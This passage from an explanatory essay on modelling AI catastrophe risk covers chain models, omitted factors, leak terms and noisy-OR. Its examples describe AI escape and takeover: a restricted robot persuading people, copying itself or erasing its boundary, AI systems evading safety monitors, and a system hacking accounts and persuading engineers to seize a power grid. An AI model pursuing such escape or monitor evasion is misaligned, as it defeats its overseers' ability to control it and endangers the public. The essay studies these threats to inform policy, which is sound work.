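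The same method works on the base model. For the government's choice between monitoring and recovery, the model must include futures in which people lose control and later regain it, because that possibility is the argument for preparing to recover control. Suppose an analyst simplifies the model by merging steps 2 and 3 into "the system takes over for good", with a probability of 0.1. The total is still 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, but the model no longer includes any futures in which people regain control, so the government can't use it to evaluate preparing for recovery.

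### Conditions for a model of extinction

Kovarik and colleagues apply the method to what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The original Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the extinction claim is true. They assume an AI that can optimise without limit, but don't claim that anyone could build one. The argument they examine has four parts, each supported by a reason.

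1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An AI with a badly specified goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or dismantle it for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object to milder disruption, which could give the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
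4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful AI will fail by default, because the real world offers many ways around them.

The example for the fourth part is a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or use some trick its designers never imagined.

Each of the four reasons yields a necessary condition (NC1 to NC4). Two further conditions, NC0 and FS (roughly, "formally solvable"), would apply to any argument.

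| Condition | What it requires | A model that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| NC0 | The modeller chose or designed the model mainly to be reasonably accurate | A world like ours, except that nobody can build advanced AI agents |
| NC1 | The things people care about are not basic elements of the model | A perfect simulation of our world, except that people care only about the value of one variable |
| NC2 | The AI can modify or dismantle virtually anything | A copy of the Earth inside the shooting game Doom, with real people as the players |
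| NC3 | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe |
| NC4 | At least one of the robot's four kinds of escape is possible | A copy of the Earth inside the building game Minecraft |
| FS | Outstanding experts could find near-optimal strategies for the AI and prove that they are near-optimal | The real world |

Each of the strange examples for NC1 to NC4 fails one of these four conditions and meets the other three, which shows that none of the four is redundant. In the Doom example, the players want to have fun, which is hard to define formally, and an AI could talk them into helping it. But most of the scenery is inert, so the AI has little to dismantle. A more ordinary example is a model in which the AI has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". It fails NC1 because the modeller has already done the difficult work of deciding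 which actions are harmful.

NC0 concerns how the modeller arrived at the model. Nobody knows that advanced AI agents are impossible, so someone who assumes they are isn't trying to be accurate, even if the assumption turns out to be true. The mathematical game of chess accurately models people playing chess, but not a war between two medieval kingdoms. Without NC0, a modeller could prove any claim by inventing a world where it holds.

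FS is less strict than the others, since a model that fails it might still be useful for experiments. But nobody could prove what an AI would do in such a model.

The economic model of trade described earlier fails NC1 because it includes killing everyone as one of the AI's predefined options. It can show when an AI would prefer that option, but not whether a badly specified goal would lead an AI to kill people in a way that nobody had labelled as killing. The base model also fails NC1, because it treats "misaligned" as a basic property that a system either has or lacks. That failure would be serious if the government wanted to know whether misalignment leads to disaster at all, but it is minor if the government accepts that it might and wants to know where to spend money.

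### Four reasons for an omission

Once a factor has turned out not to be essential to the argument, the analyst needs a reason for leaving it out. "It's only a model" is not enough. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, examines how scientists use assumptions they know to be false. An economist might assume that a country has no exports and no imports. She knows that it has both, so a critic who points this out has told her nothing new. Mäki says that such an assumption can stand for several different claims, each of which might well be true:

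- Negligibility: foreign trade is too small to matter for the purpose at hand.
- Applicability: the model is only for economies that are closed, or nearly so.
- Tractability: leaving out trade makes the model easier to solve.
- Early step: the economist will add trade in a later version.

The base model's treatment of other AI systems can mean any of the same four claims. Suppose that when the analyst set step 2 at 0.2, she considered only what the system's developer would do to stop it and ignored the possibility that other AI systems would intervene. Her reason for leaving out other AI systems determines what she has to do later.

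If a modeler leaves out factors because she thinks their effect is negligible, she should estimate how large it could be, and check again whenever the model's purpose changes. Mäki discusses the example of Galileo's law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. The resulting error is significant for a feather but negligible for a cannonball, unless the answer has to be very precise.

She might instead limit the model to a world in which one AI system is far ahead of all the others. She then doesn't have to estimate anything about the other systems, but she has to state the limit clearly, and everyone who uses the model has to check that their case falls within it. For example, a government that applied the 3% to a world with five evenly matched systems would be misusing the model.

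Tractability is the weakest of the four reasons. Including several competing systems may make the mathematics unmanageable, but that doesn't show that the simpler answer is close to the right one. The analyst needs some other check, such as a rough calculation for two or three cases. Without one, she should present the 3% as the answer to a simpler question than the one the government asked.

A modeler who leaves out a factor at an early step should plan to add it later. Until then, she should record the omission and avoid using the estimate for anything that depends on that factor. Mäki's main example of this method is the economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen's 1826 model of farming. Thünen imagined a flat, equally fertile plain with a single town in the middle. Farmers nearer the town pay more for land and less for transport. Under these assumptions, different uses of land form rings around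 the town. Later versions can add rivers, mountains and other towns, which distort the rings, but distance remains part of the explanation.

Mäki also describes a second use of Thünen's model, as a benchmark. The researcher compares the model's neat rings with a real map and tries to explain the differences using the factors Thünen left out. The base model can be used in the same way. If another expert puts the risk at 1%, the analyst can ask which omitted factor explains the difference from her 3%. She may find that the expert expects other AI systems to prevent two-thirds of the catastrophes. An omission that would make the 3% a poor forecast can be acceptable when the model is used as a benchmark.

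An analyst who writes "we ignore other AI systems" could mean that those systems would have a negligible effect, or that the model covers only a world with one dominant system. She should say which she means so that critics can direct their objections properly. Evidence that other systems would often intervene counts against the first claim but not the second.

### Could it change the decision?

Negligibility depends on the purpose, and when the purpose is a decision, the analyst can give it an exact meaning. Suppose the government will pay for a monitoring programme if deployed systems carry at least a 2% risk of catastrophe by 2050. The base model gives 3%. If an omitted factor would lower the estimate by a fraction r, the government should still pay as long as:

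3% × (1 − r) ≥ 2%

This holds when r is at most one third, so the analyst can leave out a factor only if it could lower the estimate by at most a third.

The word "could" matters because a low best guess isn't enough to justify leaving a defence out. If she expects a defence to prevent 10% of the catastrophes but can't rule out 40%, the estimate might fall to 1.8%, so the defence belongs in the model. This holds even if nobody can estimate the effect well, because leaving the defence out is equivalent to assuming its effect is exactly zero, which is a more precise claim than anyone can support. It would be better to include it with a wide range and tell the government that the decision depends on it.

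Factors that raise the estimate can't change this decision, because 3% is already above the threshold. If the estimate were 1.5%, the analyst could ignore additional defences, but she would have to include any factor that might raise the estimate by more than a third.

The nuclear industry treats simplifications in a similar way. America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, counts them as a form of "completeness uncertainty" in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment, along with screening, in which analysts drop a hazard after a rough check. The NRC emphasises how uncertainties could affect the comparison of the estimated risk with the acceptance guidelines for the decision.

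Testing omissions one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a model leaves out four defences, each of which could prevent 10% of the catastrophes that the others failed to prevent. Including any one of them would lower the estimate from 3% to 2.7%, which wouldn't change the advice. Including three would lower it to 2.19%. Including all four would lower it to 3% × 0.9⁴, or 1.97%, and the government shouldn't spend the money. An analyst who checked each defence separately would have approved all four omissions and given the wrong advice.

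The combined effect also depends on how much the defences overlap. In the base model, 300 of 10,000 possible futures end in catastrophe, and the government's threshold is 200. Suppose each defence alone would prevent 30 of the 300. If all four would prevent the same 30, 270 catastrophes remain, which is still above the threshold, so the defences can safely be left out. If each would prevent a different 30, 180 remain, which is below the threshold. An analyst who doesn't know how much the defences overlap should assume they don't, since she is trying to find out whether the decision could change.

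An analyst should not assume that omissions cancel out, for example that a missing defence roughly offsets a missing pathway. She would need estimates of both to justify that assumption, and if she had them, she could put them in the model. When she tests whether the model's estimate could fall below 2%, she should combine the largest plausible effect of the missing defences with the smallest plausible effect of the missing pathways.

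When choosing between two measures, the analyst should ask whether including a factor could reverse their order, even if it doesn't change the total risk. In the earlier comparison, monitoring looked better because it reduced the risk to 1.5%, against 2.4% for preparing to recover control. Now suppose AI systems learn to evade the monitors, so that monitoring reduces step 2 only from 0.2 to 0.18. The risk with monitoring is then 2.7%, and preparing for recovery is the better choice. Evasion doesn't affect the original 3%, because the monitoring programme doesn't exist yet.

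### Which way omissions push the estimate

Omitted pathways make an estimate too low, and omitted defences make it too high. Let M be the model's estimate, d the fraction of the modelled catastrophes that omitted defences would prevent, and q the probability of a catastrophe that happens only through omitted pathways. If the numbers in the model are otherwise correct, then:

true risk = M × (1 − d) + q

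Dung's lower bound is the case where d is zero, and his upper bound is the case where q is zero. When a model omits both defences and pathways, its estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. For example, if M is 3%, omitted defences would prevent a fifth of the modelled catastrophes, and omitted pathways add 1 percentage point, the true risk is 3.4%. If the defences would instead prevent half and the pathways add 0.5 percentage points, the true risk is 2%.

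Jackson and colleagues report a concern, raised at their workshop, that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds because nobody can model more than a few of the possible scenarios. They consider lower bounds useful for finding the main pathways or comparing interventions, but less suitable for setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe. Leaving out scenarios does lower an estimate, but they also report that most current models assume a fixed set of defences, although real defenders adapt. If the models leave out a large part of that adaptation, their estimates could be too high even with many scenarios missing. Attackers adapt as well, so the net effect isn't obvious.

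For some factors, it is unclear whether leaving them out makes the estimate too high or too low. Other AI systems, for example, might restrain a misaligned one or join it. Jackson and colleagues say that ignoring such interactions, including those among several AI agents, can bias the estimate in either direction. An analyst who doesn't know the direction has to test the factor both ways.

She should also check that the factor is missing. The words "nobody stops it" in step 2 cover every possible defender. If the person who supplied the 0.2 had already considered governments shutting down data centres, the number already reflects shutdowns, and adding a separate step would count them twice. The only way to find out is to ask the person what they had in mind, preferably when they give the number.

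### What each added factor costs

The number of possible connections between factors grows much faster than the number of factors, so a model that includes everything to avoid omissions quickly becomes complicated. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45. The base model has three parameters and three pairs. Splitting step 2 into "gains power" and "nobody stops it" adds one parameter but doubles the number of pairs to six.

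A pair matters when an error in one number makes an error in the other more likely. Using conditional probabilities doesn't remove this problem. If the analyst has underestimated how deceptive AI systems will be, both the 0.3 in step 1 and the 0.2 in step 2 are probably too low. In Jackson and colleagues' hacking example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. They say that most current risk models assume the parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

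Modelling the connections can require extra parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Participants in the workshop doubted whether extra complexity is worthwhile when the data are poor, since a detailed model may look more accurate than it is. Jackson and colleagues see the difficulty of modelling dependence properly as a strong practical argument for using as few parameters as possible.

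However, if the analyst merges the two halves of step 2 again, her model is smaller, but whoever estimates the 0.2 has to think about both events and their connection at once. Splitting the step replaces that hard question with two easier ones, plus the question of how the events are connected. This is worthwhile if there is separate evidence for each half, such as tests of what AI systems can do and records of how quickly developers detect intrusions. If both answers would come from the same expert's intuition, splitting adds very little.

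Keeping ten parameters but ignoring the 45 pairs among them is another omission rather than parsimony. Analysts usually do it to keep the model tractable, and they should test it like any other omission.

### A model too complex to solve

Kovarik and colleagues suspect that for the extinction argument, even the smallest informative model may be too large. Each of their conditions seems to make a model harder to analyse, and none of the environments they use to compare the conditions meets FS. A model that met the other conditions might therefore be too complex to prove anything about. Experiments are the alternative, but they might require building more and more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the danger is real. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

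Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility, and their evidence supports no more than that. Many of the examples are contrived because they are meant to separate the conditions from one another, and nobody was trying to find the simplest model that meets them all. There is no proof that such a model must be unsolvable. They also mention that the question might divide into independent sub-problems, each simple enough to study with a manageable model.

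The economic model is an example of studying a sub-problem. It covers only what an AI would prefer if it could safely kill everyone, and it is simple enough for a complete proof. A second model could be used to study whether an agent can get around restrictions inside its own environment, without representing human values. Neither model has to meet all the conditions, because each tests only part of the argument.

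Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conditions are closely related, which makes it hard to treat them as independent. For example, restrictions and goals can both have loopholes because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. The AI's goal also affects how hard it will try to escape. A robot that wants unlimited resources has much more reason to leave its chalk circle than one that wants to answer a single question. If one team estimates how often goals are badly specified, and another estimates how often restrictions fail for a typical AI, multiplying their results could give a badly wrong answer.

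A chain model offers a partial solution, because each part takes the earlier ones as given. The second team should study restrictions on AIs with the kinds of bad goals that the first team found. This is harder to organise than two separate projects, but much easier than building one model of everything. The teams would get an estimate that depends on how well they passed their results to each other. The pessimism of Kovarik and colleagues is therefore reasonable if the goal is to prove whether extreme optimisation would cause extinction. It is less of a problem for a government deciding whether a risk is above 2%, because that decision doesn't require a proof.

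### A register of omissions

Mäki observes that explicit idealisations are fairly transparent compared with the many things that modellers leave out without saying so. An analyst can make more of her omissions explicit by keeping a register. For each omitted factor, she records why she left it out, whether the omission probably raises or lowers the estimate, and what event should lead her to include the factor. The entries below are invented examples for the base model and the government's 2% threshold.

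| Omitted factor | Reason | Effect on the estimate | When to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system seizes power inside the company before release | Applicability: the question covers deployed systems only | Too low as a measure of total risk | The government asks about total risk |
| Other AI systems intervene | Early step | Unknown | Before the government acts on the estimate |
| Errors in the three probabilities are connected | Tractability | Probably too low | The estimate falls below 2% |
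| Governments shut down data centres in an emergency | Negligibility: prevents at most 15% of catastrophes | Too high | A national exercise shows that a shutdown would work |
| Unaffected countries help to restore control | Negligibility: prevents at most 15% of catastrophes | Too high | Countries agree to help one another and set aside resources for it |

The third entry is marked "too low" because the same mistake would probably raise or lower the likelihood of several steps together. Futures where every step is likelier than expected raise the average risk more than futures where every step is less likely lower it. While the estimate is above 2%, correcting this can't change the decision, so the analyst can leave it for later.

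A register can only contain omissions that somebody has thought of. To account for the rest, an analyst can add a leak term, the probability that the outcome occurs through causes the model doesn't list. The NRC's guidance on completeness uncertainty recommends a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so that people can notice what the model missed and respond to it.

Jackson and colleagues similarly want risk modellers to track the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it, and their confidence in it. The workshop's participants didn't agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule wasn't enough by itself. Their examples include the release of a much more capable AI model and the discovery that a core assumption is false.

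When one entry changes, the analyst has to test the others again. The two negligible defences in the register could together reduce the estimate from 3% to 2.17% (3% × 0.85 × 0.85), which is still above the threshold, so she can omit both. Suppose a national exercise then shows that an emergency shutdown could prevent up to 25% of the catastrophes. That alone would leave the estimate above the threshold, at 2.25%. But if help from other countries could prevent 15% of the remainder, the estimate would fall below the threshold, to 1.91%, and she could no longer omit both.

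## Building the model so that factors can be added

The register of omissions lists the factors the analyst may have to add later. How much work it takes to add them depends on choices she makes while the model is still small. Jackson and colleagues warn that the structure of a risk model is hard to revisit once the modellers have settled on it. Planning for later additions takes almost no work when the model has only three steps.

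### Define each step by something people could observe

*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes a model of about 30 variables that helps apple growers decide whether to treat a tree with fungicide. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables without forming loops and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. One variable is the eventual damage to the tree. "Temporary damage" means 25% less fruit this year, and "permanent damage" means 60% less this year and 15% less in every later year. Without such definitions, experts can't be sure what outcome they are assigning a probability to.

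The base model needs similar definitions. Step 2, in which the system gains power and nobody stops it, could become "the system controls money, computers or weapons without permission, and still controls them 30 days later". Step 3 could become "people have not regained control within ten years", because nobody can observe that a loss of control is irreversible. This step would count any loss that begins by 2050. Misalignment is harder to define, but the analyst can count a system as misaligned if investigators with full access to it would conclude that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

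The 30 days and the ten years are arbitrary, and if the experts had something else in mind, the analyst will have to ask them for new probabilities. But these time limits let the analyst assign factors added later to specific steps. For example, an emergency shutdown of data centres belongs in step 2 if it works within 30 days and in step 3 if it takes longer.

*Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* (Barons, Hanea and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "node dictionary", which gives the meaning and measurement of every variable. It notes that experts from different fields sometimes use the same word for a while before realising they mean different things by it. "Deploy" could easily cause this problem. An engineer might count a system as deployed when a company uses it only internally, while a lawyer might count only systems on sale to the public. The base model would then include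 takeovers before public release under the engineer's definition but not under the lawyer's.

### Modules that exchange named quantities

A module is a group of variables that affects the rest of the model only through quantities the analyst has named. In Henrion's network, for example, waterlogged soil and winter cold had the same effects on three symptoms and on the tree's susceptibility to a fungus. He therefore added a variable called abiotic stress, set it to the worse of the two stresses, and connected the four effects to it instead of to the two stresses. Each stress had three levels, so this cut the number of probabilities needed for each effect to a third. It also made the network easier to extend, because if drought had turned out to have the same effects, he could have added it to the rule for abiotic stress without changing anything downstream.

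In the base model, each step can be a module. The analyst can replace the 0.3 in step 1 with a detailed account of competition between companies and keep the other two steps, as long as the new account changes only the probability of deployment. MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), a much larger model, also consists of modules.

The proviso can easily fail. Suppose the 0.3 is made up of a 0.1 chance that a careful developer deploys the misaligned system and a 0.2 chance that a careless one does. The system then gains power unchecked with probability 0.1 in the careful case and 0.25 in the careless case. The total is still 3%:

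(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25) × 0.5 = 0.03

If a new law halves careless deployment, the total falls to 1.75%. But if the first module supplied only the overall chance of deployment, the analyst would lower it from 0.3 to 0.2, keep 0.2 for step 2, and get 2%. This is too high because the cases the law removed were the hardest to stop. To include such a law, she has to pass two quantities between the modules, one for each kind of developer.

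### Record what each probability takes for granted

The 0.2 in step 2 is conditional on step 1, but it probably depends on other things too. The expert who supplied it may have assumed that no international monitoring exists. If the analyst wrote that down, she can add monitoring later at little cost. Suppose she gives monitoring a 0.4 chance of existing and thinks it would halve step 2 to 0.1. She keeps the 0.2 as the figure for a world without monitoring and works out the average:

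0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16

The total falls to 2.4%. But if the expert had allowed for the chance of monitoring, 0.2 was already the average, and the total should stay at 3%. The analyst would then need two figures that average 0.2, such as 0.25 without monitoring and 0.125 with it. Unless she has a note of what the expert assumed, she can't tell which calculation is right.

### Nested extension

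A nested extension is a larger model that gives the base model's results when its added parameters are set to neutral values. To add an emergency shutdown, for example, let s be the probability that a shutdown stops a system that would otherwise have completed step 2:

P(catastrophe) = 0.3 × 0.2 × (1 − s) × 0.5

Setting s to its neutral value, 0, gives 3% again, and setting it to 0.25 gives 2.25%. The neutral value depends on what the parameter does. It is 1 for a number that multiplies the risk and 0 for the probability of an additional pathway. Monitoring has two neutral settings. The total also returns to 3% if monitoring certainly doesn't exist or if it makes no difference to step 2.

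The analyst should run this check every time she adds a factor. If the larger model gives 2.8% instead of 3% at the neutral value, she has accidentally changed something else, perhaps the definition of deployment. The check takes little effort, but it only catches inconsistencies between the models and can't show whether the original 3% was right.

After the check, she should replace the neutral value with a range, because leaving s at zero has the same effect as omitting shutdowns.

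### The leak term

The base model covers one pathway. If the analyst adds a leak term of 1% for all other causes, the total becomes:

1 − 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.0397, or 3.97%

The 0.97 is the chance that the listed pathway doesn't lead to catastrophe, and the 0.99 is the chance that nothing else does either. The result is slightly less than 4% because it doesn't count the same catastrophe twice. This is another nested extension, since setting the leak to zero gives 3%.

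*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013) defines the leak as the probability of the effect when all the listed causes are absent, so the calculation doesn't require the listed and unlisted causes to be independent. In 97% of futures the listed pathway doesn't produce a catastrophe, and in 1% of those something else does.

Adding the leak also changes the value of protective measures. In the base model, monitoring that reduced the probability of step 2 from 0.2 to 0.1 halved the total. With the leak included, the total falls by about 37%, from 3.97% to 2.49%, because monitoring doesn't affect the other causes.

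When the analyst later adds a pathway that the leak was meant to cover, she has to shrink the leak. Suppose she adds takeovers inside the company before release, with a probability of 0.4%. If she keeps the leak at 1%, the total rises to 4.35%, and she has counted those takeovers twice. To keep the total at 3.97%, she needs a new leak ℓ such that:

(1 − ℓ) × (1 − 0.004) = 0.99

This gives a leak of about 0.6%. Pradhan and colleagues automated the same adjustment in reverse. Their medical network had 448 variables, too many to inspect at once, so their software let users work with a small part of it. When the user left out a disease that could cause a symptom, the software raised that symptom's leak to compensate. They report a proof that this preserves the symptom's probability if the network is arranged in layers with no arrows between variables in the same layer. If a pathway added to the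 base model also affects one of the three steps, reducing the leak would not be enough.

The total can change. If the new pathway surprises the analyst, she may decide that she had underestimated what else could go wrong and keep a larger leak, but she should do so deliberately.

### Where the leak's value comes from

The leak is sometimes easy to find. *Towards an intelligent assessment system for evaluating the development of algorithmic thinking* (2025) describes a model that infers pupils' skills from their answers. A pupil with none of the relevant skills can still guess right, so the leak for a question with four options is 1/4.

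Nothing similar exists for AI catastrophe. An analyst could look at smaller incidents and count how many fit none of her pathways. If a quarter did, she might suppose that unlisted causes would also account for a quarter of catastrophes, which would again suggest a leak of about 1%. This argument is weak because small accidents may have quite different causes from large ones. She could also ask an expert to estimate the leak. Carlsmith in effect estimated one when he allowed a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises.

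Dung's objection to a survival story called "everything else" also applies to any precise figure for the leak. A wide range is better than leaving the leak out, as with an uncertain defence. A leak between 0.1% and 5% gives a total between 3.1% and 7.9%.

However, an analyst can also use a leak to hide ignorance. Suppose her colleagues all believe the risk is 10%. She can match their figure by setting the leak at 7.2%, and nobody can point to a step that is wrong. With a leak of 10%, the total is 12.7%, and more than three quarters of it comes from causes the model contains no information about. Such a model is little help in choosing a policy. The analyst should report the total with and without the leak, say what she had in mind when she chose the leak, and never adjust the leak to reach a total she already believed.

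### Adding many causes to one event

Suppose the analyst wants to explain how a system gains power, and has five possible causes: it can hack computers, persuade officials, earn money, copy itself or operate weapons. Each is either present or absent. A full probability table needs a number for every combination of causes, so k causes require 2^k numbers. Five causes require 32 numbers, which few experts could estimate sensibly, and a sixth would raise the total to 64.

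A leaky noisy-OR needs only k + 1 numbers, which is six for five causes. For each cause i, the expert gives the probability c_i that it would produce the outcome by itself. The sixth number is the leak ℓ. The outcome fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, and the unlisted causes fail too:

P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × Π (1 − c_i)

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all the causes present. If the leak is 0.02, and the system can hack (0.1) and persuade (0.2) but has none of the other abilities, the probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 29%. To add a sixth cause, the analyst needs only one new number and can keep the other six. If the new number is zero, the model gives the same results as before.

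The wording of the question matters. Henrion's expert judged that an apple tree grows late in the season with probability 0.6 after a warm autumn, 0.8 after late pruning, and 0.1 when none of the listed causes is present. The first two figures already include the 0.1, so Henrion's formula removes it from each of them before combining them:

1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) = 0.91

The expert's direct estimate for both causes together was 0.9. The method came close to this using four numbers instead of eight, but it wasn't always so accurate. For damage to fine roots, a version of the method for variables with several levels needed five numbers instead of 18, and its largest error was 0.15.

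The method assumes that causes act independently, meaning that each has the same chance of producing the outcome whichever other causes are present. The formula still works if the causes tend to occur together, as when a system that can hack is very likely to be persuasive as well. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) considers the assumption natural for diseases, since a disease is typically enough to cause its symptoms, and two diseases don't cancel each other out. It concedes that causes probably interact, but treats the formula as a good approximation.

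For AI systems, the interactions could be large. Suppose the controls of a power grid accept a command only if it comes from a valid account and an engineer confirms it by telephone. To send a command, a system would have to both hack into an account and persuade the engineer. A system that can do both might have a 60% chance of gaining power, about twice the 29% from the formula. The analyst can give the combination of hacking and persuasion its own number and use the noisy-OR for everything else, which takes seven numbers instead of 32.

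### Keeping versions

The software that Pradhan and colleagues wrote also stored every variable and arrow that a user added or deleted, and every change to a probability table. It showed differences between versions in different colours. The base model needs only a short log, with one change per version:

| Version | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Base model | 3% |
| 1.1 | Add a leak of 1% | 3.97% |
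| 1.2 | Add an emergency shutdown with s = 0.25 | 3.23% |
| 1.3 | Raise step 1 from 0.3 to 0.4 after new evidence about deployment | 3.97% |

Versions 1.1 and 1.3 give the same total, even though by version 1.3 dangerous systems had become more likely and society had become better at stopping them. Someone who saw only the totals would think nothing had changed. If the analyst had made both changes at once, even she might not have noticed that they cancelled out.

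The log should also include changes to definitions. If she extends the 30 days in step 2 to 60, the old 0.2 was an estimate of something different, even if she decides to keep the number.

### What happens when people try to reuse models

If models were built like this, one team could take a module from another. Experience with Bayesian networks, which researchers have used for decades in fields like medicine and engineering, suggests that this rarely works at present. *Reusability of Bayesian Networks case studies* (Babakov, Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2025) surveyed 147 papers and found that only 18% gave enough information for anyone to reuse the network. Asking authors for a reusable network succeeded in 12% of cases.

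The missing information is often impossible to reconstruct. *Applied Bayesian Networks Rely on Expert Knowledge and Scarce Data Sharing* (2026), a preprint without peer review, classified 3,661 recent papers. In almost half, the researchers relied on expert knowledge alone to decide how the variables were connected, and only 3.5% of the papers provided working links to data. When an arrow comes from an expert's judgement and nobody wrote down the reasoning, later researchers can't derive the arrow again.

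Publishing the network is not enough either. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) found that only 5% of papers gave evidence that their model would generalise, and found nothing to suggest that any of the models was in clinical use. This problem will probably be worse for AI risk models, because the systems they describe change so quickly.

Some researchers are trying to improve matters. Leonelli (2024) noted in *bnRep* that three existing collections held just 31, 75 and 46 networks, and set out to build a larger one. The collection published in 2025 contained 530 networks from 388 publications, all in a standard format. Barons and colleagues offer a checklist of what to report, including variable definitions, the source of each part and the tests the modellers ran. They suggest that the model's purpose is the most important item.

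Jackson and colleagues suggest that AI risk models could share components, such as standard descriptions of attackers' steps or of recurring risk factors. Teams could then avoid duplicating work and compare their results more easily, but they would have to agree on common concepts and on who maintains them. For cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues think MITRE ATT&CK is a good place to start. It is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real attackers use, and at least one group has already used it to divide AI-assisted attacks into steps. No equivalent catalogue exists for loss of control.

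This must be partly because ATT&CK's compilers could study real attacks, whereas nobody has observed an AI system permanently taking power. A shared vocabulary for loss of control would have to rely more on theory, and its compilers might disagree about whether to include a gradual transfer of power. A vocabulary also doesn't include probabilities. Two teams can both use the label "gains unauthorised access" but need very different probabilities if one is modelling a bank and the other a laboratory.

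### Rice's objection

All these techniques assume that an analyst can add or correct one part of a model and keep the rest. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models don't divide up like this. According to Rice, most philosophers who defend idealised models assume that a model has accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the inaccurate parts distort only things that don't matter. He thinks both assumptions are often false.

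His first example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of a gas, where R is a constant. The theory behind it assumes that the molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another and have statistically independent velocities. These assumptions are all false of real gases, but without them physicists can no longer use the statistical methods that make the theory work. They therefore can't remove the false parts of the theory and keep an accurate remainder.

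In Rice's other main example, the false assumptions concern things that matter. The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics describes two variants of a gene, with frequencies p and q. It predicts that the three possible pairs will have frequencies p², 2pq and q² in every later generation. The model assumes an infinitely large population, with no natural selection, mutation or migration. Every real population is finite, so chance alone changes its gene frequencies. The model leaves out this effect, even though it makes a difference in every case the model is meant to explain.

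The base model may have the same problem. It treats a takeover as a single attempt that either succeeds or fails. If power instead shifts back and forth for years between people and many AI systems, it isn't clear what "nobody stops it" means, and all three numbers are based on a mistaken picture of what happens. The neutral-value check wouldn't reveal this, because the extended model would still return 3%.

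One reply is that some idealised models can be divided up, as Rice allows, and a chain of conditional probabilities is a better candidate than the gas law. The multiplication rule is true of any three well-defined events, so it isn't an idealisation. If step 3 turns out to be 0.4, the analyst can correct it without changing the 0.3. This reply works for the arithmetic but not for the experts' estimates, which may all depend on the same false picture.

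The second reply comes from Rice's own account of why distorted models are useful. The ideal gas law shows how a gas's pressure would change with temperature, even though real gases behave that way for different reasons. Rice explains this by "universality", meaning that systems with very different components can show the same large-scale patterns. A modeller might similarly say that the base model shows how the risk would change if monitoring improved, even if it misdescribes the takeover. But nobody can check the base model against real AI takeovers, as physicists can check the gas law against real gases, so for now the modeller can do little more than hope that this reply is right.

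### When to rebuild

The clearest sign that Rice's objection applies to an analyst's model is that a new factor forces her to change modules it shouldn't affect. If adding emergency shutdowns means re-estimating all three steps, the steps were never separate. It is also a bad sign if a new factor has no neutral value that restores the old total, or if the modules have to exchange more quantities every time she adds a factor.

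A growing leak is a more gradual warning. If it exceeds the risk from the listed pathway, most of the risk lies outside the model's structure, and refining the three steps is probably a waste of time. Loops are a harder limit, because neither a chain nor an ordinary Bayesian network can represent them directly. For example, if a partial takeover makes further deployment more likely, step 2 affects step 1.

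Sometimes it is better to build a second model than to extend the first. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop increasingly agreed that the field will need several models, partly because different questions call for different structures. The three steps might still be enough for the government's choice between monitoring and recovery, even if a question about many competing AI systems needs a different structure.

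An analyst who rebuilds the model should keep the old version. If she restricts the new model to one system, one attempt and the old pathway, it should give a result close to the old estimate of 3%. If it doesn't, she should be able to say which old assumption caused the difference.

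## Adding dependence, timing and competing events

An analyst can address many criticisms of a chain model by adding to it. For example, the analyst can add a shared cause for two steps, or the possibility that someone solves the problem before the catastrophe happens, and keep the base model's three steps.

### When two steps share a cause

Nobody knows how hard it will be to align powerful AI, and the answer affects more than one step. If alignment is hard, developers are more likely to deploy a misaligned system by mistake, and their tools for controlling it will probably be worse too. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability:

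| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: deployment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Step 2: unchecked power | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Step 3: irreversible loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 8.75% | 0.25% | 4.5% |

The three steps have the same average probabilities as in the base model, but the risk is 4.5% instead of 3%. Suppose there are 2,000 possible futures, and alignment is hard in 1,000 of them. Developers deploy a misaligned system in 500 of the hard futures, and it gains power unchecked in 175. They deploy one in only 100 of the 1,000 easy futures, and it gains power in 5. The system therefore gains power in 180 of the 600 futures with deployment, which is 30% instead of the base model's 20%. Half of these losses of control are irreversible, so 90 of the 2,000 futures, or 4.5%, end in catastrophe.

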